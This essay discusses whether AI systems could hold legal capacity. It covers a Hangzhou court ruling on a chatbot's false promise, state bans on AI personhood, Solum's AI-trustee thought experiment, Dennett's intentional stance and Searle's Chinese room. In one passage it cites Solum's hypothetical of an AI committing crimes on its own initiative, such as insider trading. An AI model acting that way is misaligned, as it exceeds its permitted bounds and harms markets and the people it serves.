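# Competence or Understanding: What the Law Should Require for Legal Capacity

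## What legal capacity is and why AI systems do not have it now

Legal capacity is the power to change one's own legal position by one's own acts, and to answer for those acts. An adult uses it when signing a lease or becoming a trustee, and is held responsible when a court orders them to pay for careless driving. Small children have almost none, and adults can lose it through illness. Businesses now let AI systems answer customers, place orders and negotiate terms, so lawyers and philosophers have started asking what such a system would have to show before the law could treat its acts as its own. Some hold that competent performance should be enough. Others would also require the system to understand what it is doing, and a third group expects the answer to depend on the purpose of the legal rule.

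A Chinese court recently decided a case about a chatbot's promise without taking any of these positions. On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot ran on its developer's own large language model (LLM), a system that learns to predict text and then usually gets further training in following instructions. It described a campus that the university does not have. When Liang objected, it repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the content turned out to be wrong. Liang then gave it the admissions information from the university's website, and it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot had promised to pay, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal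 newspaper 浙江法治报.

The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a note by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the judgment to December 2025. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026, but December must be right, because the court's announcement of 29 December described the judgment as in force.

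The court gave two main reasons why the chatbot's promise did not bind its developer. First, an AI system "does not possess civil subject status", as Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* translates it, so it cannot make a declaration of intent, the expression of will from which civil-law systems build contracts. Second, the developer had not authorised the chatbot to speak for the company. It had not used the model as a tool for forming or conveying its own intentions, and a thing without civil status could not be its agent, representative or even messenger. The court added that ordinary social attitudes and business practice gave a user no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise, and that the developer had never announced that it was willing to be bound by the model's output.

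According to published accounts, the court tested neither the chatbot's competence, meaning how reliably its commitments came true, nor its understanding of what owing money is. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comment 浙江法治报 printed beside its report, treated the whole issue as whether an AI system is an independent civil subject. Citing the Civil Code, Cheng answered that it is not, because it is not a human being in the biological sense and no Chinese statute has given it that status, and these reasons would apply however reliable the chatbot was.

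The court also rejected Liang's other claim, that the false information had wronged him. It classed the chatbot as a service, so strict product liability did not apply and Liang had to prove fault. Although the chatbot had produced the false statements, the court examined only the developer's conduct, and it found that the developer had taken adequate care. The developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the interface, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which the system looks up documents before it answers. Liang also failed to prove any loss.

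### Personhood and capacity

The Hangzhou ruling depended on legal personhood, the status of being able to hold legal rights or duties at all. Personhood and capacity are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but a newborn has full personhood and almost no capacity. A newborn can inherit a house and can sue through a guardian over an injury at birth, but cannot sell the house or be held responsible for breaking a vase. Fourie (2026) draws the same distinction in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, using the term "legal agency" for the ability of legal persons to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through what they do. On Fourie's account, children, people with severe mental impairments and unresponsive patients may all be persons without having much legal agency.

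A competent adult has both and exercises both in person. A company also has both, but it can sign and decide only through people. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, explain that personality was extended to organisations because they advance human interests and rely on the cognitive skills of their human representatives. Both sides of the AI debate can therefore cite the company as an example. It shows that the law does not require every legal person to have a brain, but it is weak evidence about software acting alone, because people have always been closely involved in what companies do.

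*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) divides legal persons into natural persons, who exist before the law recognises them, and fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates. Some countries have created fictional persons for rivers. On the paper's analysis, such a person is strictly an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. A legislature could likewise make an AI system a legal person by statute but appoint human guardians to do all its acting, in which case the system would have personhood without legal capacity.

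The German Civil Code distinguishes three capacities: *Rechtsfähigkeit*, the capacity to hold rights; *Geschäftsfähigkeit*, the capacity to enter into transactions; and *Deliktsfähigkeit*, the capacity to answer for wrongs. Every human being can hold rights from the completion of birth, but children under seven can neither enter into transactions nor be held liable for wrongs. From seven to seventeen, children generally need a parent's consent for any transaction that is not purely beneficial to them, but they owe damages for a wrong unless they lacked the insight to recognise their responsibility for it. A ten-year-old who needs a parent's consent to buy a bicycle can therefore still be liable for breaking a neighbour's window.

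Chinese civil law has a similar structure, which explains how little the Hangzhou court needed to decide. In the wording of City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, the court held that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights". That capacity is the first requirement, so once the court found it missing, it had no reason to ask whether the chatbot was fit to transact. The German scheme also suggests that an AI system could have one legal capacity without the other. It might qualify to make contracts but not to be held liable for injuries, or the reverse, because the two capacities have never had to rest on the same abilities.

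### Three ways of deciding who has capacity

The law has long used three methods to decide who may act for themselves. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities described them in a 2014 general comment and objected to using any of them to take legal capacity away from disabled people. The Law Commission for England and Wales had used much the same scheme in its 1995 report on mental incapacity.

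Under the status approach, legal capacity depends on membership of a class, and the Hangzhou ruling is a pure example. People gain the power to make most binding contracts at eighteen, however shrewd or foolish they are. English common law once denied married women the power to contract in their own names, and Roman law, as Novelli and colleagues recall, denied slaves full personhood. Status rules are easy to apply, and everyone can see in advance where the line falls. But they take no account of the individual before the court, and historically they have mostly excluded classes of people who should never have been excluded.

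Under the outcome approach, whether a person had the capacity to make a decision depends on what they decided. Doctors apply it, perhaps without noticing, when they conclude that a patient must lack capacity because she has refused an operation that would save her life. This approach is flawed because it lets people decide for themselves only if they decide sensibly. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 rules out inferring incapacity from an unwise decision alone.

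The remaining method is the ability test, which assesses whether a person can understand and weigh a particular decision. It is the only method based on the individual's mind, and its result can differ from one decision to the next. Someone in the middle stages of dementia may be able to choose a care worker but not to judge the sale of a house.

The ability test rests on an old view of the kind of being that law addresses. The legal theorist Ngaire Naffine calls those who hold this view rationalists. For them, law's person is a reasoning agent who can understand a rule and act accordingly. Fourie cites Naffine's name for this figure, the "responsible subject", whose model is the classic contractor who answers for his own civil and criminal acts. But the law also recognises babies and profoundly disabled people as persons, and they do not fit this view. Philosophers call this the argument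 from marginal cases. Novelli and colleagues report that it is used on behalf of animals, to argue that if personhood depends on reasoning, some animals have a better claim to it than some humans. They also report the opposite view, that legal personality never required purposeful action and may exist to protect the vulnerable or to serve the community.

Rationalism works better as an account of legal capacity than of personhood, which is broader. It explains why a baby cannot sell a house. It also does not depend on species or material, so it does not exclude machines at the outset. It leaves open whether reasoning means producing the right responses to reasons or grasping them.

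### Competence, understanding and the meaning of conduct

Under the competence standard, reliable, appropriate performance is enough for legal capacity, whatever produces it. Suppose a purchasing program has placed forty thousand orders for a hospital, all within budget and on terms that both the hospital and the supplier honoured. Under this standard, that record would establish the program's legal capacity without any inquiry into its inner life.

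The understanding standard also requires a grasp of what one's words and acts mean. A retired bookkeeper with advanced dementia may still fill in the date, sum and signature on a cheque correctly, long after losing any idea that the cheque moves money. Under this standard, filling in the cheque is not an exercise of capacity, no matter how many cheques the bookkeeper completes correctly.

The competence standard resembles the outcome approach because both judge results. An outcome test judges whether a single decision was wise, while a competence test would judge a long record of performance. Someone would still have to decide what counts as performing well, and the law lets adults perform badly. A man who loses every bet he places keeps his legal capacity to bet. An AI system that had to earn capacity through its record would have to meet a standard that no adult human does. That may be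 sensible, but it needs a separate argument.

The dispute is largely about why the law relies on conduct. Courts can't observe what people are thinking, and in much of private law they apply an objective standard, judging conduct by how a reasonable person would see it or would have acted. There are two different explanations for this practice.

On the evidential reading, the law looks at conduct because conduct is the best evidence of a mind. A raised hand at an auction counts as a bid, on this reading, because people who raise their hands there nearly always mean to bid.

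On the constitutive reading, only conduct matters in law, and there need not be a mind behind it. At an auction, the raised hand is itself the bid. A man who was waving to a friend has bought the clock if a reasonable onlooker would have taken the wave for an offer, whatever he meant by it.

For human beings the two readings give the same result nearly all the time, because human conduct comes with a human mind behind it. Courts could therefore apply objective tests for well over a century without settling which reading was correct. With software, the connection between conduct and mind is broken, or at least in doubt. This makes no difference if conduct is all that matters, but if conduct matters as evidence of a mind, a court has to ask how good that evidence is when it comes from software. A system that learned its phrasing from human text might well produce the words of a promise whether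 or not anything in it corresponds to promising.

Supporters of the competence standard therefore tend to need the constitutive reading, and supporters of the understanding standard rely on the evidential one. But someone could accept the evidential reading and still think that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable system is decent evidence of a mind. Nor does the constitutive reading guarantee a result in an AI system's favour. In its remark about reliance, the Hangzhou court considered only how an ordinary user should take a chatbot's words, without referring to a mind behind them, and the remark still counted against Liang.

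### The law in December 2026

Alexander and colleagues found in their survey that AI systems count as objects rather than subjects everywhere the law has ruled on the question. When an object causes harm, the law traces the harm to a person, such as the manufacturer of a defective car or the owner of a dog. If it finds no such person, it treats the event as an act of God.

In the United States, the standard statement on the legal status of software is a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Restatements summarise the common law and do not bind judges, though judges often follow them. Under the comment, computer programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them and cannot be principals or agents. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user's legal position is the same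 as with any other faulty tool. Statutes on electronic commerce are consistent with this view, since they let programs form contracts for the people behind them without making the programs parties. The words "at present" in the comment leave room for change, but it gives no test for when a program could be a principal or agent.

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, generalised the approach taken in Hangzhou by issuing 24 provisions to guide judges in AI disputes. Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the provisions do not treat AI as a responsible legal actor. They place responsibility on the people and firms that develop, provide or use it, with fault as the default basis of liability. In Europe, the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, but the European Commission did not take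 it up. Novelli and colleagues note that the EU has no power to decide who counts as a person in national law.

American state legislatures have gone further and tried to settle the question by statute. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, including four that have become law in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

Idaho was the first state to bar legal personhood for AI, in 2022. The bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), an article in the Wake Forest Law Review. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, but preserves the status of companies and municipalities.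 North Dakota's ban, which became law in April 2023 according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), excludes AI from the state's general definition of a person. The Utah Legislature (2024) prohibited any governmental entity from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI and other listed things, including bodies of water and atmospheric gases. Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its act excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code, according to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

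All four are rules about who may hold rights and duties, and none rests on a finding that AI is not sentient. At least the earlier ones owed more to a dispute over the rights of rivers than to any view about software. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) obscures this distinction by grouping them with measures that deny AI consciousness, and it lists Tennessee's as pending two months after it became law. It fairly objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. It also reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's statute in court on separation-of-powers grounds, in a case still pending in June 2026.

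The bills that mention sentience are those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, and none of them is among the four enacted. The best known is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the legislature's record. As introduced, it would "declare artificial intelligence systems nonsentient" and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. Even this would be more a declaration than a finding of fact. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the sponsor appealed to the doctrine that humans bear the image of God.

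Other sponsors worry that companies will blame their software. The stated aim of an Oklahoma bill was to prevent this. It passed the state's House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 but got no further than the Senate's general order in April, according to LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026). In June, its sponsor was discussing new versions of some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a similar bill in September, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). It would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability.

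Knowing whether an AI system is sentient, meaning able to feel, would not settle whether it has legal capacity, because the law has never granted capacity on that basis. Companies can sign contracts even though they have no feelings, and being able to feel does not give a baby the capacity to sign one.

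## The case that competent performance is enough

The classic argument for the competence standard comes from *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, in which Solum (1992) asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee. A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, invests it and pays out the proceeds as the trust's founder (the settlor) has directed. Trustees need full legal capacity because they legally own the assets, make contracts about them and must make good any loss caused by their carelessness. Philosophers had argued for decades about whether a computer could really think, with nothing practical depending on the answer. Solum wanted to see how much of that argument would matter to a court deciding who could run a trust.

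### From adviser to sole trustee

The story has three stages. In the first, the program helps a human trustee manage many simple trusts. It places the investment orders, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return. When it receives notice that a beneficiary has died, it follows the trust document's instructions. The human makes the final investment decisions and checks the program's work against the terms of each trust.

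By the second stage the program invests better than people do. Trusts generally do worse when their human trustees override the program, so settlors begin to add a term requiring the trustee to follow its advice. The trustee now signs what the program prepares, collects a fee and can take on thousands or tens of thousands of trusts, because hardly any need attention. If a beneficiary writes threatening to sue, the program flags the letter, reports on the trust's records and drafts a referral to the lawyers.

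Finally, a settlor names the program as trustee instead of a human. The settlor may want to save the human trustee's fee, or may worry that human trustees sometimes embezzle and sometimes overrule the program when its decisions are better.

The program need not improve between the second stage and the third. The beneficiaries already depended on its performance at the second stage, and the human trustee contributed little more than a signature. Anyone who accepts the second stage but objects to the third has to explain why the signature mattered. One fair answer is that it gave the beneficiaries somebody to sue, but that reason is about money and blame, and it would hold even if the trustee had never understood any of the investments.

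Existing law gave Solum little help. The second *Restatement of Trusts* allowed human beings, governments and corporations to be trustees. The human beings it listed included infants and insane persons, although a Virginia court had removed an infant as trustee in 1916. The law admitted people as trustees by status, and courts dealt with unsuitable ones afterwards. For a new kind of candidate, Solum thought the "first inquiry" should be whether it was competent to administer the trust. Whether it had an inner mental life was "simply not a useful question" in that inquiry. A beneficiary who gets the right sum on the right day has what the settlor wanted the trust to provide. Someone who denies that the program knows what a share price is can still agree that it picks shares well.

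### Judgment and blame

Trustees sometimes need to exercise discretion, which seems different from following even a large and elaborate set of rules. Solum calls this the judgment objection and takes it seriously. In a standard example from trust law, a trustee is instructed to invest in bonds of the Imperial Russian government. When a revolution makes the bonds worthless, a court will direct the trustee not to buy them, but a program might keep buying them and treat the low price as a bargain. A trustee also has to be fair between beneficiaries, for example when a widow living off the income needs more money and can have it only at the expense of whoever will inherit the capital. A trustee facing a lawsuit has to decide whether to settle, and notice if the lawyers are running up fees.

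A careful drafter can avoid some of this. The trust document can widen the choice of investments, rule out special payments, or hand the trust to a human as soon as someone sues. But no drafter can foresee everything, and an emergency clause works only if the program can recognise an emergency. Solum also warns against romanticising human trustees, who often make bad decisions in litigation and sometimes let legal fees use up the trust. He still sets a high bar. He found no category of trustee licensed for simple trusts only, so an AI trustee would have to cope with novel situations, questions of fairness and lawsuits. In 1992 he did not expect such a machine soon. A current language model can readily explain why nobody should buy the bonds of a fallen government, but noticing the problem during a routine purchase is harder than answering a question about it.

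All of this makes the test of competence harder without adding a test of understanding. A defender of the understanding standard may reply that a separate test is unnecessary, because a system that could handle whatever turned up would have to understand what a trust is for. If so, the two standards would admit the same trustees and differ only in what a court should examine. The competence standard would then have a practical advantage, since a court can examine a record of decisions.

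A further doubt is whether a human standing by for emergencies would be the real trustee all along. Solum compares this to a settlor who appoints a friend as trustee and agrees with the friend that someone else will take over if serious trouble arises. If none does, nobody would say afterwards that the real trustee was an unidentified lawyer who never had anything to do with the trust.

Solum has more difficulty with blame. If the program invests carelessly, insurance can compensate the beneficiaries, and the premium might even be lower than a human trustee's. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can put a program in jail. Solum replies that a system that cannot steal needs no deterrence, and that this inability is a reason to prefer it. The reply holds only for the limited system in the story. In a footnote he allows that a more intelligent one might commit crimes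 on its own initiative, such as trading on inside information from other AI systems. He also concedes that ideas of human competence are tied to ideas of responsibility and desert, and that he cannot make much sense of a program deserving punishment. This is a real gap in the case, because legal capacity includes answering for one's acts, and competence plus insurance covers only compensation.

### The missing something

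Solum considers the philosophical objections in full in a second story, in which an AI system goes to court to claim constitutional rights. It argues that nobody can own it under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. The owner's lawyers reply that it lacks some necessary quality. Solum noticed that replies of this kind share a form: some quality X is essential to being a person, no AI system could have X, and a system that behaves as though it had X shows only that it can simulate X, which is different from having it.

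He considers six candidates for X: a soul, consciousness, intentionality, feelings, interests and free will. He rejects the objection about souls because a decision that binds people of every religion and none should not rest on a contested theological premise. He rejects the objection about interests for much the same reason, since it depends on a particular idea of the good life. For the other four he argues, with variations, that experience of dealing with AI systems should settle the matter.

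Intentionality, the technical term for the property of being about something, as a belief is about the world, matters most for legal capacity. Without it, the words "I accept your offer" would be about nothing. The best-known argument that computers lack it is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Solum doubted that judges and juries would have much patience with this argument. In a world full of capable AI systems, people would say that the one driving their car "knows all the good shortcuts". If it was practical in daily life to treat such systems as having beliefs and intentions, the intuition that the Chinese room produces "would not cut much legal ice".

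The phrase can mislead when quoted alone. It comes from the story about constitutional rights, where Solum thinks that questions about mental states are relevant and that Searle's objection might have some force. He calls Searle's argument completely irrelevant to whether an AI system could be a trustee. The phrase is also a prediction about juries, and a good argument can fail to persuade a jury. Solum supports it with a point about language. If everyone came to say that AI systems know and intend things, and found it useful to talk that way, Searle could protest that he meant something else by "know", but he would need to give other people a reason to keep using the word his way.

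The last step of the pattern goes from "it behaves as though it had X" to "it merely simulates X". Solum rejects the idea that simulated intelligence is no more real than a simulated earthquake. He argues that a simulated earthquake cannot do what earthquakes do, whereas a system that talks and decides like a competent adult can take a person's place in a great many jobs, including a trustee's.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, gives another reply. A computer that simulates rain does not get wet, but neither does a human brain that is thinking about rain, so staying dry cannot be what marks something as a mere simulation. This answers the crudest version of the objection but not the harder one, because the brain's thought is about rain and the dispute is over whether anything in the computer is about rain too. Brensing regards that dispute as scientifically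 untestable and irrelevant to governing AI systems, which leaves it unresolved.

Solum limits his argument in two ways. First, the AI system would bear the burden of persuasion. In all human experience only creatures with brains have understood anything, so he expects judges and juries to be more sceptical of a computer than of a humanoid visitor from another planet, and he thinks they would be right to want more than the behaviour of a thermostat. Second, convincing behaviour could turn out to be misleading. Science might arrive at a well-confirmed theory of how the brain produces consciousness, and someone might then build a system that produces only the outward symptoms. Knowledge of the system's inner processes would then override the evidence of its behaviour, even if everyone had become used to treating it as a person. He accepts that the same holds for intentionality.

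The second limit relies on the evidential reading, in which conduct is evidence of a mind. Solum holds this reading for constitutional rights, where the law protects someone for their own sake. For a trustee, whose role is to serve others, he is close to the constitutive reading. His position therefore supports the competence standard for offices and transactions, but gives it much weaker support elsewhere.

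### Other minds and the intentional stance

In the imagined trial over the AI system's freedom, its lawyer points out that nobody can look inside a neighbour's head to check for a mind either. The argument goes back to Turing (1950). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a questioner, communicating in writing, tries to tell a machine from a human being. One objection was that a machine might write a sonnet and still feel nothing, so its performance would prove nothing about thought. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another man thinks is to be that man. Instead of continually arguing about this, he wrote, people usually keep to the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

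This argument is strong as a point about fairness, because it would be odd to demand from a machine a proof that no human being could give. But the convention of attributing minds to other people rests on more than politeness. As Brensing observes, people infer minds in one another from anatomy and shared evolutionary descent as well as from behaviour, and anatomy and descent provide weaker support the further a case is from the human one. With an AI system, only behaviour is left, and much of it is patterned on human writing. The argument therefore shows that certainty is too much to ask for, but not that the same behaviour is equally good evidence whoever or whatever produces it.

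The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a less demanding approach, which he called the intentional stance. In the procedure that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes from him, one decides to treat a thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. One then works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to get it.

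Dennett's favourite example is a chess program. Suppose that its queen is undefended and its human opponent attacks the queen with a bishop. Predicting the program's next move from the voltages in the computer's circuits would be hopeless in practice, and reading the code and tracing its search through thousands of positions might take weeks. But one could also reason as if the program were a human player who wants to win, sees the bishop and knows that a queen is worth more, and so will move the queen or take the bishop. That takes a second and is usually right. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, and there is no further fact, beyond the success of the predictions, about whether it really has beliefs.

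This would suit a court well. The other side in a negotiation already predicts a purchasing program by asking what it wants and what it knows about prices, and on Dennett's view there is nothing deeper to find out about its beliefs. Critics think this is suspiciously easy. The essay *Tool or Colleague?* (2026), adapted from a book against personhood for AI, accuses Dennett and the lawyers who rely on him of sliding between the claim that it is useful to pretend a computer has intentions and the claim that some computers undeniably have them. It also discusses the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby's remark that such machines are "persons' artifacts". The chess program is predictable as a player that wants to win because people who wanted it to win built it that way, so the purpose that makes the stance work may be theirs. Late in life Dennett himself warned against "counterfeit digital people"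 and suggested harsh penalties for the companies that make them. One can share his worry about passing machines off as people and still accept the stance, but the warning does show that he did not think the stance led easily to legal status.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List accepts Dennett's method of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as an agent, but rejects his definition of an agent as anything that can be successfully predicted this way. List calls something an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on its representations in pursuit of its goals. On his view, successful prediction is good evidence that a thing meets these conditions, but doesn't make it an agent. The evidential and constitutive readings of legal conduct differ in the same way, with the same practical consequence. If predictability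 is only evidence, examining a machine's internal workings could overturn the conclusion that it is an agent.

### Acting for others without being a person

Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, apply the stance to commercial law. They start from an ordinary shopping website, which makes contracts that its operator may never see. They consider five explanations of why those contracts bind, ranging from treating the program as a mere tool, with the operator answering for everything it does, to treating it as a legal person. They think personhood is unnecessary for this purpose. They expect the tool theory to survive for some time because it is convenient, but to look less and less realistic as programs come to settle terms themselves.

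Of the five, the boldest short of personhood is to treat the program as its operator's legal agent, with authority to bind the operator. The 2006 *Restatement* comment and the Hangzhou court both reject this. One common objection is that an agent must be a person. Chopra and White answer that Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet could make contracts for their masters. The example shows that an agent can have the power to change legal positions without being a legal person. It doesn't show that a mindless agent could have that power, though, because a slave who bought grain for his master understood what buying was.

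They respond more directly to the objection that programs lack the intellect to exchange promises. A website that sends the buyer correct details and updates the seller's records does what a human telephone clerk used to do, but more reliably. They think this performance should be enough to credit it with the right "intentional" states, and they do not see how courts could decide such matters except by taking the intentional stance. They also doubt that a legal system would refuse personality to a system that behaved in the right way merely because of its internal architecture, since its behaviour governs its dealings with other people. Solum does not go as far, because he would let knowledge of a system's inner workings override the evidence of its behaviour.

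Even agency law, the branch of law that Chopra and White find most favorable to their proposal, contains a small test of understanding. It requires little of an agent, so a child who could not make a contract for herself can make one for an adult. But the agent must be of sound mind, which means that she must understand the nature of the act. Chopra and White admit that this rule would need adapting before it could fit artificial agents without human-like intelligence. Their proposal would have to remove the test or redefine it as a test of performance.

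Their choice of theory also changes who bears a loss. Suppose a program malfunctions and sells a thousand televisions at a tenth of their price. If the program is a tool, the operator bears the loss but may have a claim against the program's designer. If it is an agent, the operator can disown sales outside the program's authority, and the customers cannot sue the program because it is not a person. If it is a person, the customers can sue it, but this helps them only if it has money. Chopra and White therefore rank the ability to hold and pay out money high among the qualifications for personhood, alongside practical ability and well ahead of consciousness.

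### What companies prove

The argument most people find hardest to answer is that companies can own property and make contracts without a brain or feelings, so it seems arbitrary to require a machine to have a mind. Brensing gives the current version of this argument, treating legal personhood as a bundle of rights, duties and powers that legislators can assemble to suit a purpose. Companies received legal personhood because it solved practical problems, such as keeping liabilities in one place and holding capital together for longer than a human life.

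This argument is sound for personhood. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, opposes personality for AI systems but agrees that most legal systems could create it if they chose. But a company exercises legal capacity only through people. Chesterman notes that most jurisdictions require directors to be human beings, and that fines on companies are meant to influence their human managers. Under England's model articles for private companies, a director leaves office if a doctor certifies a lasting incapacity to do the job. The company itself understands nothing, but the law tries to some extent to ensure that the people acting for it do. This suggests that an entity without understanding can have legal capacity through people who understand, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have capacity if nobody involved understood.

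Solum noted that corporations may serve as trustees, but he called this "not decisive" because they have human directors and chief executives. He added in a footnote that an AI system would have owners and programmers, so the difference might be smaller than it looks. By that reasoning, an AI system could also rely on the understanding of the people behind it. But directors take part in a company's decisions, whereas an AI system can make decisions without its programmers. List draws the distinction more generally, saying that human beings make up a group agent but typically only cause an artificial agent to exist.

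The best defence of the corporate argument is that a company's decisions are not simply its members' decisions. Suppose a company's rules require it to build a plant if the board finds that the site is safe, the demand is real and the money is available. Each of the three directors doubts a different one of these, so every finding passes by two votes to one and the company builds, although all three directors think it should not. List cites formal results showing that a group can hold a view that no member shares. He also discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. He concludes that some organisations are agents in their own right and that it can make sense to hold them responsible as such.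 He also suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics.

This weakens the idea that the company borrows its decisions more than the idea that it borrows its understanding. Nobody on the board believed that the plant should go ahead, but each director knew what a safe site was and what it would mean to build on an unsafe one. The company's decision combined their judgments.

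List considers in his footnotes the possibility that an organisation may respond to reasons only because its members do. He says that what matters is that the organisation responds, by whatever mechanism, and that a machine might do so by a different one. This is a fair account of what is possible, and he does not claim that any existing AI system responds to reasons in this way. He also sets a demanding standard for fitness to bear responsibility. An agent must be able to judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgment, have access to the information it needs, and control its choice. People must be able to challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. A program that has handled forty thousand orders without a mistake might fail every one of these requirements. List therefore supports the competence standard in holding that being electronic does not rule out capacity, but he requires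 more of a machine than that standard does.

In Brensing's own design, the AI system would act through an operating company with a limited purpose. A natural person would control a holding company above it and would keep formal liability, a right of veto and the power to shut the system down. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is in preparation. The design addresses the worry that firms would use artificial persons to dodge their debts, which critics of electronic personhood have pressed for years. It also goes further than the ordinary company, whose representatives usually know what they are signing. The human at the top might understand none of the operating company's contracts and provide only supervision, through the power to stop them.

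A cleaner test would be a company with no people in it. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that loopholes in United States business law already allow this if a human forms a limited liability company, uses its rules to put an AI system in charge, and then resigns. Chesterman calls this a "somewhat tortured interpretation". If a court enforced such a company's contract, knowing that no human had taken part in it or stood behind it, the competence standard would have a precedent that ordinary companies do not provide.

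## The case that symbols without meaning are not enough

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known attempt to show that something could perform like a competent adult without understanding what it was doing. Solum thought the argument irrelevant to trustees and unlikely to persuade a jury, but anyone who defends the understanding standard needs it or a similar one.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program of Schank's type could answer that he didn't, because the programmers had given it a "script" of general information about restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that such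 a program literally understood the story.

Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese symbols, with rules in English for matching symbols across batches by their shapes and choosing which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a "script", a "story" and "questions". They call the rules a "program" and the symbols he returns "answers". In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To a reader, his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. Yet he understands all of the English and none of the Chinese, and a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks.

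In 1984 Searle put the general point as an argument with three premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They work on symbols by shape, without regard to meaning.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics. Their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices to produce it.
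4. Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor suffice to produce them.

The Chinese room supports the premise that syntax is not enough, because it is supposed to be a case where all the syntax is present but there is no semantics.

Searle's argument is narrower than people often assume. He grants that the room gives perfect answers, so he is not predicting that machines will perform badly, and no improvement in their performance could refute him. As late as 2001, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Damper dismissed the argument as useless because a program that could converse like a Chinese speaker was science fiction. Fluent programs now exist, which makes the thought experiment less fanciful but does not change its logic.

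Searle thought that brains are machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial brain or a Martian made of different stuff might think too. He denied only that anything could understand "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program". He also did not object when people say that an automatic door knows when to open. He thought the metaphor was natural because tools extend their makers' purposes, but wrote that "no philosophical ice is cut by such examples". Solum's remark about legal ice reads like an answer to that sentence.

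### The replies

Many critics of Searle argue that the man is only one part of a system, doing the job of a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese. People who give this systems reply accept that the man does not understand Chinese. They reject the premise that syntax is not enough, or at least deny that the man's ignorance supports it.

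Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and converse in Chinese outside the room, still without understanding the language. The whole system would then be in him, so if he did not understand Chinese, neither would the system. Searle also objects that the reply would attribute understanding too widely. If an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach might qualify, because at some level of description it processes information too.

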